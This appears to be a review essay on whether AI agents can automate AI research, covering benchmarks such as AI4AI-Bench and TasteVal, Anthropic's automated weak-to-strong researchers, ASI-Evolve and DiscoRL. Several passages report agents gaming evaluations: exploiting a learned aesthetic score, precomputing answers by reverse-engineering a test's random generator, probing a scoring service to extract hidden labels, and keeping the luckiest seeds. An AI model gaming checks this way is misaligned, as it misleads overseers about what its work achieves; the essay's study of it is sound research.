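In some runs, the agents do appear to learn. On the mathematics test, Claude Sonnet 5 made eight attempts that never scored above 15%, then changed its approach and scored 55%. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol studied the model's failures and added examples of checking and submitting finished work. Its scores rose from 3% to 9% over several attempts.

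The agents could also use Claude Opus 4.8 to generate worked solutions for the training data, so a weaker model could learn from a much stronger one. An agent trying to surpass the best existing model would have no stronger model to learn from.

In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues asked an agent running Kimi K2.6 to improve Kimi K2.6 itself, again with Claude Opus 4.8 available. The model scored 33% on SWE-bench Pro before training. The agent's first scored version got 8%, because a faulty conversion had removed the results of tool calls from the training data. The agent found and fixed the fault, and later versions reached 21%.

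To test whether training itself was lowering the score, the agent also trained a version on a single short example, which should have changed almost nothing. That version scored 22%, also far below 33%, so part of the loss may have come from chance or from how the system ran the trained versions, rather than from bad data. Even so, this attempt at self-improvement failed on a test where data from similar agents had helped a much weaker model.

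### Hardware limits and accumulated gains

Chi and colleagues argue that work on systems code eventually reaches the limits of the hardware. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, and its memory can deliver only so much data. Engineers summarise the two limits in what they call the roofline:

maximum speed = min(P, B × I).

P is the chip's peak operations per second, B is the bytes per second that memory can supply, and I is the operations the program does per byte. On a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and memory that supplies 4 trillion bytes per second, a program that does 100 operations per byte can run at no more than 400 trillion operations per second. If an agent reorganises the program to do 250 operations per byte, the limit rises to 1,000 trillion, the chip's peak. Further gains would require a calculation with fewer or faster operations, or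 a better chip.

A company whose training code already ran at 40% of its chips' peak could therefore make it at most 2.5 times faster. Compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so that speedup would equal roughly eight months of growth, and the company could get it only once on the same chips.

Within that limit, small improvements compound. Ten changes that each make the whole program 10% faster together make it 2.6 times as fast. Later training runs can use the faster code, and the company can use the saved computing time to train a larger model or run more experiments. Combined with better settings and data, this could produce a better successor, even if no single change were interesting.

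But settings and data have limits too. In the autoresearch comparison, Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement after about 300 trials. Chi and colleagues point out that the stock of human text is finite, and that synthetic text largely repeats what a model already knows. New chips and model designs create more room for improvement, because each needs its own code and settings. A long series of successors built only by this kind of optimisation would therefore depend on people or other agents to keep supplying new chips and designs.

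## Agents asked to change how a model learns

A better training algorithm can help every later model, while faster code may help on only one kind of chip. Developers have benefited from Adam, a widely used rule for updating weights, ever since researchers invented it. Chi and colleagues argue that if recursive self-improvement (RSI) is to compound, most of the compounding has to come from better training algorithms. They released the benchmark AI4AI-Bench in August 2026 to test whether agents can develop them.

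Earlier tests could not isolate agents' ability to change how a model learns. In PostTrainBench, agents could do well by choosing good data. In autoresearch, agents could rewrite all the training code but did not beat the best classical software, which tuned only 14 numbers.

### Tuning a run and changing the algorithm

What matters is which part of the code an edit touches, not how long the edit is. One task in AI4AI-Bench trains a reward model, which scores answers, on pairs in which one answer is better than the other. The standard loss for a pair is

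loss = −ln σ(r_better − r_worse),

where r is the model's score for an answer and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the model gives the better answer a score of 2 and the worse one a score of 1, the loss is 0.31. An agent that doubles the learning rate leaves this formula alone, so it is tuning. Suppose that it instead changes the formula to

loss = −ln σ(r_better − r_worse − 1).

The same pair now has a loss of 0.69, and training pushes the two scores apart more strongly. The one number the agent added changes what the model learns from each pair.

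Whether an edit counts as changing how a model learns or as tuning a hyperparameter depends partly on how people wrote the original code. If the code had already included a subtracted margin set to zero, the same change would have counted as tuning a hyperparameter.

Chi and colleagues used a language model to sort the agents' edits. They counted four kinds as changes to the run: training length and save frequency, the hyperparameters, which saved version to keep, and how much of the model to train. They counted another four as changes to how the model learns: the loss, the source of supervision, the update rule and the training data. This second group covers more than the training algorithm, since an agent can change the data without changing the algorithm.

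### Ten repositories and a hidden evaluator

The benchmark uses ten research repositories, each with working code for a different kind of training or model-building. An agent has four hours on one B300, a powerful data-centre chip, to read the code, edit it and run experiments. It can test its ideas against a quick proxy measure as often as it likes. It then submits only the edited code, without any weights it has trained.

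Chi and colleagues then run the code from scratch for up to twelve hours. An evaluator that the agent cannot access scores the last three saved versions, and the best score counts. The original code goes through the same procedure. On some tasks the proxy uses part of the final test data, so the test is not always fully held out, but no agent can try its ideas on the final measure.

The ten tasks have different measures, so the benchmark converts each result to a common scale. A useless model scores 0, the shipped code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. If q is the quality of a result that beats the shipped code,

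score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (q − q_shipped) / (q_perfect − q_shipped).

In the pruning task, for example, the code must remove about 70% of the weights of a language model while doing as little damage as possible. The measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The shipped code gives 53.4, and one submission reached 16.2. That closes 71% of the distance to a perfect perplexity of 1, but the benchmark takes logarithms to get back to the loss:

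(ln 53.4 − ln 16.2) / (ln 53.4 − ln 1) = (3.98 − 2.79) / 3.98 = 0.30.

The submission therefore closed 30% of the distance, for a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

A perplexity of 1 would mean predicting every token of the test text with certainty, which no language model can do. Several of the other optima are just as unrealistic, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent could have done much better. Nobody knows how well an excellent researcher would score, because Chi and colleagues did not test people.

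### A few large gains and many small ones

Chi and colleagues tested six models, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Each of the 29 resulting configurations attempted every task once. The table shows the best result on each task.

| Task | Measure | Shipped code | Best of 29 | Score of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a programming model | Problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.11 |
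| Train a model to play Sokoban | Puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Teach a small model mathematics from a teacher model | Answers correct | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.12 |
| Train a reward model | Preference score | 74.9 | 77.1 | 0.18 |
| Train a model on preferences | Instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.41 |
| Train an image generator | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| Make a model forget some of its data | Balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
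| Train a generator of molecules | Loss (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.13 |
| Average 72 image models into one | Accuracy | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.14 |
| Prune a language model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.42 |

The average score over all 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 0.191. In 124 attempts the agent made the code worse, and 19 of those produced no usable model.

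Sokoban and pruning raised the average a great deal. Attempts at them averaged 0.34 and 0.33, while attempts at the other eight tasks averaged 0.12. On the programming task, even the best attempt gained the equivalent of only about two problems out of 175. Occasional successes can also raise the average more than failures lower it, because a perfect result gains 0.9 and a complete failure loses only 0.1.

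The image result may partly reflect reward hacking. The training algorithm optimises the same learned beauty score that the final evaluation uses, so a model could have done better by exploiting errors in that score.

### What the agents changed

The analysis of edits excluded Kimi K3, leaving 280 submissions, of which 17 contained no change that the language model could classify. Of the other 263, the 141 that changed only the run averaged 0.126, and the 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226.

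The difference is much larger than its standard error of 0.022, but Sokoban accounts for nearly half of it. Without that task, the averages are 0.128 and 0.182. Stronger models also changed the learning procedure more often, so some of the gap may reflect the models rather than the changes, but the same ordering held within four of the five models.

On Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, the shipped code uses reinforcement learning, which raised the share of puzzles solved from 11.7% to only 17.0%. The agents that reached 100% replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated many puzzles, labelled each step with the best move, and fine-tuned the model to copy those moves. One also used DAgger, an established technique in which the model plays on its own and the program adds the correct move for each position the model reaches. The model then learns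 how to continue after its own mistakes.

This was a sensible and very effective change to how the model learned. But it depended on being able to compute the right moves, and an agent training a better AI researcher has no program that can compute the right research decisions.

The comparison with the shipped code also reflects training time, not just algorithms. The shipped Sokoban training finishes in about 46 minutes, while a submission could train for up to twelve hours, and agents had instructions to make good use of that time. This explains why 96% of the classified submissions changed how long the code trained or how often it saved. Longer training alone rarely produced a large gain, but it may have contributed to some.

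The best pruning submissions benefited from extra training too. The supplied code removes weights in a single pass and stops. One agent changed the rule for choosing and adjusting the surviving weights, then trained the pruned model by distillation, first layer by layer and then as a whole. Its first attempt had a perplexity of 572, which the agent traced to a bug that made the pruning step read data from the model's last layer instead of its first. The finished version reached a perplexity of just over 13.

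In the model-averaging task, another agent first made its test about 500 times faster, so it could try a combination of the 72 models in 0.38 seconds. It then compared five methods and found that learning the weights of the average by gradient descent did no better than a simpler procedure that added models one at a time. Chi and colleagues praise these agents for measuring or diagnosing the problem before acting, and note that few others did. The methods were mostly familiar, so these cases show skill in choosing and applying ideas more than in creating them.

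### How often a solution is new

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for novelty directly. In its study, AutoResearchEval, seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each of 36 tasks three times. The tasks had time limits of two to twelve hours and began with working but deliberately poor code. Li and colleagues examined each model's best attempt at each task, for a total of 252 solutions.

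Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into eight categories. For each task, it had a description of the standard techniques and had to decide whether a competent practitioner would recognise a solution's core idea as one of them. Neither skilful implementation nor a large collection of known techniques counted as novelty, and when in doubt the model had to choose an ordinary category. People then reviewed every solution it labelled novel.

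Only three solutions (1.2%) kept the label:

- GLM-5.2 found a way to build a circuit that compares numbers without extra working bits, by combining reversible gates with an algebraic form of logic.
- Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the image was moving, shifting the previous frame accordingly and correcting what remained.
- LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in its weights. It found a few bits in the layers that rescale the network's internal numbers, where a small change could disrupt everything downstream.

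All three solutions used familiar components in ways that the standard approaches did not suggest. None came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, even though these models scored highest when each was judged by its best attempts. Only the video solution involved building a better model, and none changed the general way language models learn.

In the largest category, 111 solutions (44%) combined several known optimisations. Another 16 solutions exploited the evaluation. In one of these, the task was to calculate how much a million pairs of strings differed. A Claude agent worked out how the test generated its supposedly random strings, calculated all the answers before the timer started, and then looked them up.

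The count of three is conservative because the reviewers checked only the solutions that Claude Opus 4.8 had labeled novel. They could remove false positives but not find novel solutions it had missed. Only seven of the 36 tasks concerned model development. The others involved making software faster, solving puzzles and writing code for graphics chips, where good engineering can earn a high score without a new idea. Li and colleagues did not apply the same test to the experts' reference solutions, so there is no human rate to compare with the 1.2%.

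### Comparing agents with people

*When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' methods with 327 published human methods on six tasks, including image classification and forecasting. It divides each method into modules and records the choice made in each. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ, so a method that swaps one component of a published design is at a distance of one from that design.

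The agents had up to 24 hours and ten submissions per task. About 45% of their methods matched a human design in every module, and another 28% differed from the nearest one in only one module. Only 3.2% did not fit the structure that the human methods defined. The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 combinations of agent, task and access to reference papers, but eight of those were on the same task, classifying emotions in text.

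These figures suggest imitation, but a method "within the human design space" may still include new choices, because Yang and colleagues added to the space any new choice an agent made within an existing module. They also built the space from the human methods, so those methods fall within it automatically. It would be fairer to build the space from older papers and measure how many later human methods fall outside it. Most human research might also look derivative by that test.

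*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark that compares newer models directly with human experts. It gives both the same eight machine-learning problems and up to 40 hours on one chip. The models and experts choose the experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them, so the result depends mainly on research taste and less on programming skill. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

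Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that it used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The problems had clear scores and quick tests, which frontier research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell by about half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

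Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model with web access classify 540 of the models' submissions. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published components, "modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contained a component that did not exist in the literature. The language model classified none of the submissions as invented, and it found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones.

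The experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of these submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Experts can therefore do good research under these conditions without inventing anything, so the models' lack of inventions does not show that they lack an ability the experts used. But 24 experts are too few to establish how often people would invent something. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing no inventions. With no inventions in 540 submissions, the models' rate is probably below about 0.6%, assuming that the submissions are independent and the labels correct.

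*TasteVal*'s standard for novelty is stricter than AutoResearchEval's, which could count a new use of familiar components as novel. Under *TasteVal*'s standard, the solutions of GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0 might all have counted as composed or modified rather than novel. A claim that agents "never" have new ideas and a claim that they "occasionally" do can therefore describe much the same behaviour.

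More recent models seem to make deeper changes. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, no more than one in 30 submissions from each model before GPT-5.6 Sol were modified solutions. Runs that used compute more efficiently also generally contained more composed and modified solutions.

AI4AI-Bench may be out of date for the same reason. The strongest model it tested was Claude Opus 5, and *Bench the Weights* (2026) lists 16 models released between September and mid-November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Four hours is also very little time to develop a training algorithm. Agents get many more chances to find one in systems designed for longer searches, such as ASI-Evolve.

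### Unwilling or unable

The effect of reasoning effort in AI4AI-Bench suggests that agents often choose not to change how a model learns. At the lowest effort setting, only 8% of submissions made such a change. The share was 39% at low effort, 33% at medium, 49% at high and about 64% at the two highest settings. The average score rose from 0.094 at the lowest setting to 0.196 at the highest. Chi and colleagues conclude that more effort mostly increases agents' "nerve", their willingness to attempt a deeper change.

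Their figures support this only in part. If attempting a deeper change were all that mattered, raising the share from 8% to 64% would have raised the average by about

(0.64 − 0.08) × (0.226 − 0.126) = 0.056.

The actual rise was 0.102, so higher effort probably made the agents more capable as well as bolder. Twelve of the 19 attempts that produced no usable model came from the two lowest effort settings. In the GPT-5.6 models, going from the lowest to the highest setting raised the typical number of evaluations per task from 4 to 16.

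Scores also did not rise steadily with effort for every model. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.288 at medium effort but 0.190 at the second-highest setting. Nearly all of the drop from high effort to the second-highest setting came from Sokoban, where it no longer reached 100%. Each setting had only one attempt per task, so this drop could easily be due to chance.

Prompts can also lead agents to attempt larger changes. Li and colleagues let an outer agent improve a harness, and the new version regularly prompted the agent using it to check whether progress had stalled and a larger change was needed. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The agent evidently already had the ability to do this, but the rewrite changed the programming language, not the learning algorithm.

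Other failures look more like poor judgement. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found that agents began with varied ideas but drifted towards exhaustive hyperparameter searches and combinations of existing models. Claude Code repeatedly described a standard learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough. Asking such an agent to be more original might not help much, because it cannot reliably tell which ideas are original.

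More thinking has not been enough to produce inventions either. Nearly all the reasoning models in *TasteVal* ran at their highest setting, and none of their submissions counted as invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments. It then predicted results and searched the literature more widely. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, but the uncertainty range included no improvement.

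The effort result is therefore good evidence that agents are unwilling to make some changes they are able to make, but it doesn't show that they could invent a new way of learning if they tried. To separate unwillingness from inability more clearly, researchers could give all the agents the same reasoning budget and require half of them to change the loss or update rule. Reluctance would have been the obstacle if that half produced better models, but if they made more changes without producing better models, the limit would be their ability to find useful changes.

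Even a capable agent may have little reason to invent on these benchmarks. In Yang and colleagues' study, none of the 23 methods outside the human design spaces ranked in the top quarter for its task. In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test of computer-chip design, agents proposed a new mechanism once in 72 submissions, and it made the result worse. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples. An agent with four hours has little reason to look for a new method while easier improvements remain. A harder test would use problems on which the known methods have stopped improving, and give agents enough time to try again after their first new ideas fail.

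## Agents that found methods better than the human baseline

An experiment at Anthropic came close to such a test. It used a problem on which published methods did poorly, and the agents had five days instead of four hours. They did far better than the researchers who had worked on the same problem, which is some of the strongest evidence that agents can devise methods.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

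In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, unreliable model labels a set of examples and a larger model learns from the labels. Ideally, the larger model uses what it already knows to outperform the small one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the small model stands in for those people.

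The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

Here w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and c is the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels but reaches 70% with the teacher's, the PGR is 0.5.

In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time, at a total cost of about $18,000.

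The human baseline is weaker than this comparison suggests. The two researchers were tuning existing methods rather than trying to invent better ones, and if they worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples with the most confident labels, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68, nearly triple the human score, which suggests that the baseline was easy to improve on.

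### What the agents proposed

Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran its own experiments, and posted its findings to a shared forum and its code to a shared store. In earlier trials, agents shared findings through a searchable database, but they found only what they already knew to look for. Sharing worked better when each agent could browse a local copy of all the findings.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and reached only about three times the human baseline. A fixed workflow also made the agents less effective, because it stopped them from running a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full experiment.

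One method, which scored 0.93, began by searching the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated better replies from worse ones without using any labels. It gave more weight to examples on which this pattern agreed with the teacher, and fine-tuned the student on them. It then tried small random changes to the student's weights and moved the weights in directions that raised the average of

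(1 − |p + p′ − 1|) × |2p − 1|.

Here p is the student's probability that the reply shown first is better, and p′ is the same probability after the two replies swap places. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 is confident and consistent, and scores 0.8, while one that gives 0.9 both times is favouring whichever reply comes first, and scores 0.16. The method repeated the procedure 16 times and combined the results.

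Another method, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example. It used Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with the untrained student's prediction, then trained the student on the resulting probabilities.

These methods go well beyond hyperparameter tuning. The first, for example, trains the student partly on an objective that uses no labels from the teacher. But the main components, including the label-free search for a consistent pattern, are established techniques that the agents chose and combined. This is useful research, but it would not count as invention under *TasteVal*'s strict standard.

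### Gaming the score

Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes, but let the agents make unlimited submissions of predictions to a scoring service. Some agents extracted labels from the service by changing the prediction for one test example at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.

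The researchers also tested the agents on two other tasks, checking mathematical answers and computer code, and in both the agents found ways to avoid the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using such tricks.

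The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because agents could optimise against the test scores. The transfer tests are better evidence. The researchers took two methods that agents had developed on chat replies and applied them to mathematics and coding, adjusting only the hyperparameters. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which is still about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied on the student's own untrained judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

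People chose the problem, built the datasets and wrote the scoring rule, and Anthropic says it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes proposing research directions as "the only meaningful role a human played". That description understates how much the agents depended on the evaluator. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) divides research taste into proposing novel candidates and scoring them faithfully. The agents did most of the proposing but could not be trusted to score the candidates.

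### A broader test of the same approach

The starting directions may matter less than they first seemed to. A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), compared 30 runs that began with an experienced researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

In this study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including flattery, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent had about 30 minutes of training time per attempt. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on several benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. Agents could not train the model on a stronger model's answers, and the researchers hid one more benchmark from them for testing. The top-scoring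 method improved the model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers made proposals. However, the comparison gave the agents an advantage. The researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea, could not revise it after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

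Most of the agents' methods followed the literature closely. On flattery, 98% used one published approach, and on power seeking, 95% used another. When the researchers accepted only proposals that a language model judged sufficiently novel, the agents produced more novel methods that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In separate simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery. Agents can move further from published work when required to, but that doesn't reliably produce better methods.

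### ASI-Evolve

The weak-to-strong agents improved how a model learns from bad labels, which is a narrow part of model development. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied one system to architectures, pretraining data and training algorithms.

In each round of ASI-Evolve, a language model reads selected earlier attempts and relevant notes from published papers, then writes a new program and explains the idea behind it. The system runs the program and measures the result. A second component then writes a short analysis of the logs, which the system stores for later rounds. In tests on a geometry puzzle, progress stalled for long periods without the analysis. Without the notes, the system started slowly but still improved.

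| What the system searched for | Human-designed comparison | Best result | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | DeltaNet, 51.04% average accuracy | 52.01% | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
| Pretraining data | Original data, 40.17 average score; DCLM, 42.42 | 44.13 | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | GRPO, 45.92% on olympiad problems | 50.96% | 14 billion parameters, 250 training steps |

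In its architecture search, ASI-Evolve looked for forms of attention that need less computation. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. DeltaNet and similar designs keep a compressed summary of earlier tokens, so computation grows in proportion to the text's length. Over 1,773 rounds, ASI-Evolve found 105 designs that beat DeltaNet in medium-sized tests.

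The best design's lead of 0.97 points over DeltaNet is nearly three times that of Mamba2, a leading human design. But most of this lead came from tests that had also guided the search. The design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those tests and by only 0.25 on six tests that the search had not used. Xu and colleagues did not compare the designs with an ordinary transformer. They also warn that the designs may run more slowly than human ones, because the system did not write optimised code for the chips.

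The successful designs mostly added gates that set, for each piece of text, how much the model relies on nearby words and how much on the long-range summary. Xu and colleagues traced 48.6% of the 105 successful designs to ideas from published papers and 44.8% to the system's own earlier results. They classed the other 6.6%, about seven designs, as novel. Novel designs made up 10.1% of all attempts, so they were less than two thirds as likely to succeed as the others.

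The system wrote instructions for cleaning different kinds of pretraining data. It tried each set on 500 documents, then rated a sample of the results. The winning instructions removed leftover web formatting, duplicates and personal information, and kept content that mattered in a particular subject. None of these operations is new, but people take a long time to write good rules for every category of text.

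The average gain from the cleaned data is hard to interpret because almost nine tenths of it came from four multiple-choice tests on which the model trained on the original data did little better than guessing. The cleaned data may have taught the model more facts or helped it learn to answer multiple-choice questions. On several other tests, including reading comprehension, the model trained on the cleaned data did slightly worse.

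### How new was the training algorithm?

The third search started from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. If answer i has reward r_i, its weight in the update is

A_i = (r_i − m) / d,

where m is the group's mean reward and d is the standard deviation. One of ASI-Evolve's algorithms instead compares each answer with every other answer in the group and averages the results. In its simplest form, with G answers, this is

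A_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_(j≠i) tanh(r_i − r_j).

The function tanh limits the influence of very large differences. But if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, as is common in mathematics, the formula simplifies to

A_i = tanh(1) × G/(G − 1) × (r_i − m).

The new formula is GRPO without the division by d, multiplied by a constant. For example, if two of eight answers are right, GRPO gives each right answer a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. The new formula gives 0.65 and −0.22, the same three-to-one ratio. Removing the division changes how much easy and hard questions count relative to each other, but not the relative weights of answers to the same question.

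The algorithm also set different limits on updates for good and bad answers, and it randomly ignored some of the most influential tokens to keep the model from relying too heavily on particular words. A second algorithm capped the total size of each update.

ASI-Evolve's best algorithm raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20.0% to 31.7%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is three or four problems. Three of the algorithms also improved results outside mathematics. The comparison stopped after 250 training steps, so it can't show whether the new algorithms produce a better final model or only speed up early learning.

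All three searches refined frameworks that people had supplied. They changed more than hyperparameters, and the architecture search found its designs in a field where human experts were already competing. The experiments show progress on separate parts of a successor, but Xu and colleagues do not report combining the three improvements in one model, or using such a model to run ASI-Evolve to design the next one.

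### A learning rule that nobody wrote

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev et al., *Nature*, 2025) went further from human designs, without using a language model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the formula that turns rewards into changes to an agent's weights. DiscoRL replaces much of that formula with a neural network, called the meta-network, and trains it to make agents learn well.

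The training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the meta-network updates an agent that is playing a game:

θ′ = U(θ, η).

Here θ is the agent's weights, θ′ is its weights after the update, and η is the weights of the meta-network. In the outer loop, the system measures the reward J that the updated agent earns and calculates how a small change to η would have affected it:

dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη).

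It then changes η in the direction that increases J. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. After many repetitions with a large population of agents, it becomes an effective learning rule that can train new agents on games that weren't used to develop it.

The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specifies. Human-designed algorithms usually rely on a value function, an estimate of future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had called it an open question whether machines could discover alternatives to such basic concepts. In DiscoRL, some of the unspecified predictions came to indicate when large rewards were coming and how varied the agent's future choices would be.

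The researchers first trained a rule on 57 Atari games, then a stronger one, Disco103, on 103 games. DiscoRL matched or beat leading human-designed algorithms on several large benchmarks, including games it was not trained on. It also worked on agents much larger than those used to discover it, and the rules improved as the researchers added more varied games.

People still chose the games and their rewards, the kind of network that would represent the rule, and the method for training it. Disco103 also keeps a conventional value estimate, trained with a hand-written loss that Luo (2026) describes in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*.

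Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tested Disco103 on six tasks with small agents and much shorter training than in the original work. DQN, a human-designed algorithm published in 2015, did better on four of the tasks. Luo found that Disco103 seemed to recover faster than DQN when the controls of a simple game reversed, but the advantage disappeared once both algorithms could store the same amount of past experience.

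Gaspard also tried to remove the need for human-designed games by training a new rule on sixteen games generated by random neural networks. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 evaluation games but scored below DQN on most of them. Its training was tiny compared with DeepMind's, so it's unclear whether more training would close the gap.

Of the three systems, DiscoRL comes closest to producing a new framework, because optimisation, rather than a person, found its central update rule. It still trains neural networks by gradient descent to maximise reward, so it is not a new learning paradigm. But it shows that a better learning rule can be found without a better theory, and researchers are still working out how the rule uses its memory of earlier learning. An LLM agent that set up a similar search would not need to think of the new rule itself.

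### From small models to frontier models

All three systems searched with small models because a search needs many trials. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. By this estimate, each of ASI-Evolve's first-stage architecture tests, which trained a 20-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, took about 1.2 × 10^17 operations. All 1,773 rounds at that size would take about 2 × 10^20 operations, roughly a quarter of the compute for a single test at the largest size. A frontier training run of 10^26 operations would take about 130,000 times as much compute as that largest test.

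ASI-Evolve limited the compute it needed by testing designs on small models first and retesting only the promising ones on larger models. Retesting removes ideas that work only at small scale, but the search can still discard ideas that need a larger model. Wen and colleagues found that ideas relying on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on their small models, which may have been too weak to use them.

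Some improvements carry over to larger models. The best ASI-Evolve architectures kept an advantage in models 65 times larger than those in the first stage, and the methods of Chen and colleagues still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, these increases in size are small compared with the remaining gap to frontier models.

Anthropic tested one of the weak-to-strong methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain of 0.5 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the one based on Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested on the production system. The Bayes' rule method needs the student model to predict usefully, before training, which reply is better, and Sonnet 4's predictions were too weak to correct the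 labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these predictions poorly, because they asked the model to choose A or B without reasoning first.

A later attempt on a production model went better. Chen and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% may be slightly too high, because the agent chose its data using the same kind of audit that produced the score.

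This experiment came closer than the others to an AI system working on its successor, but the agent could change only the data, and its task was to make the model safer, not more capable. The released Opus 4.8 came from Anthropic's own training process. There is no public evidence that any frontier language model uses the weak-to-strong methods, an ASI-Evolve design or Disco103.

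## How far AI has sped up development at Anthropic

Nobody outside Anthropic can see which of Claude's ideas, if any, reach the company's frontier models. But Anthropic publishes measures of how much of the work Claude does, and in 2026 it let an independent group inspect its records to estimate how much faster its models were improving.

### How much of the work Claude does

Before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic put the share at more than 80% in May 2026. By September it was over 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

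In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer also merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The filing gives a figure of over 45 times for the third quarter, though the two figures may not count code in the same way. Anthropic says that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

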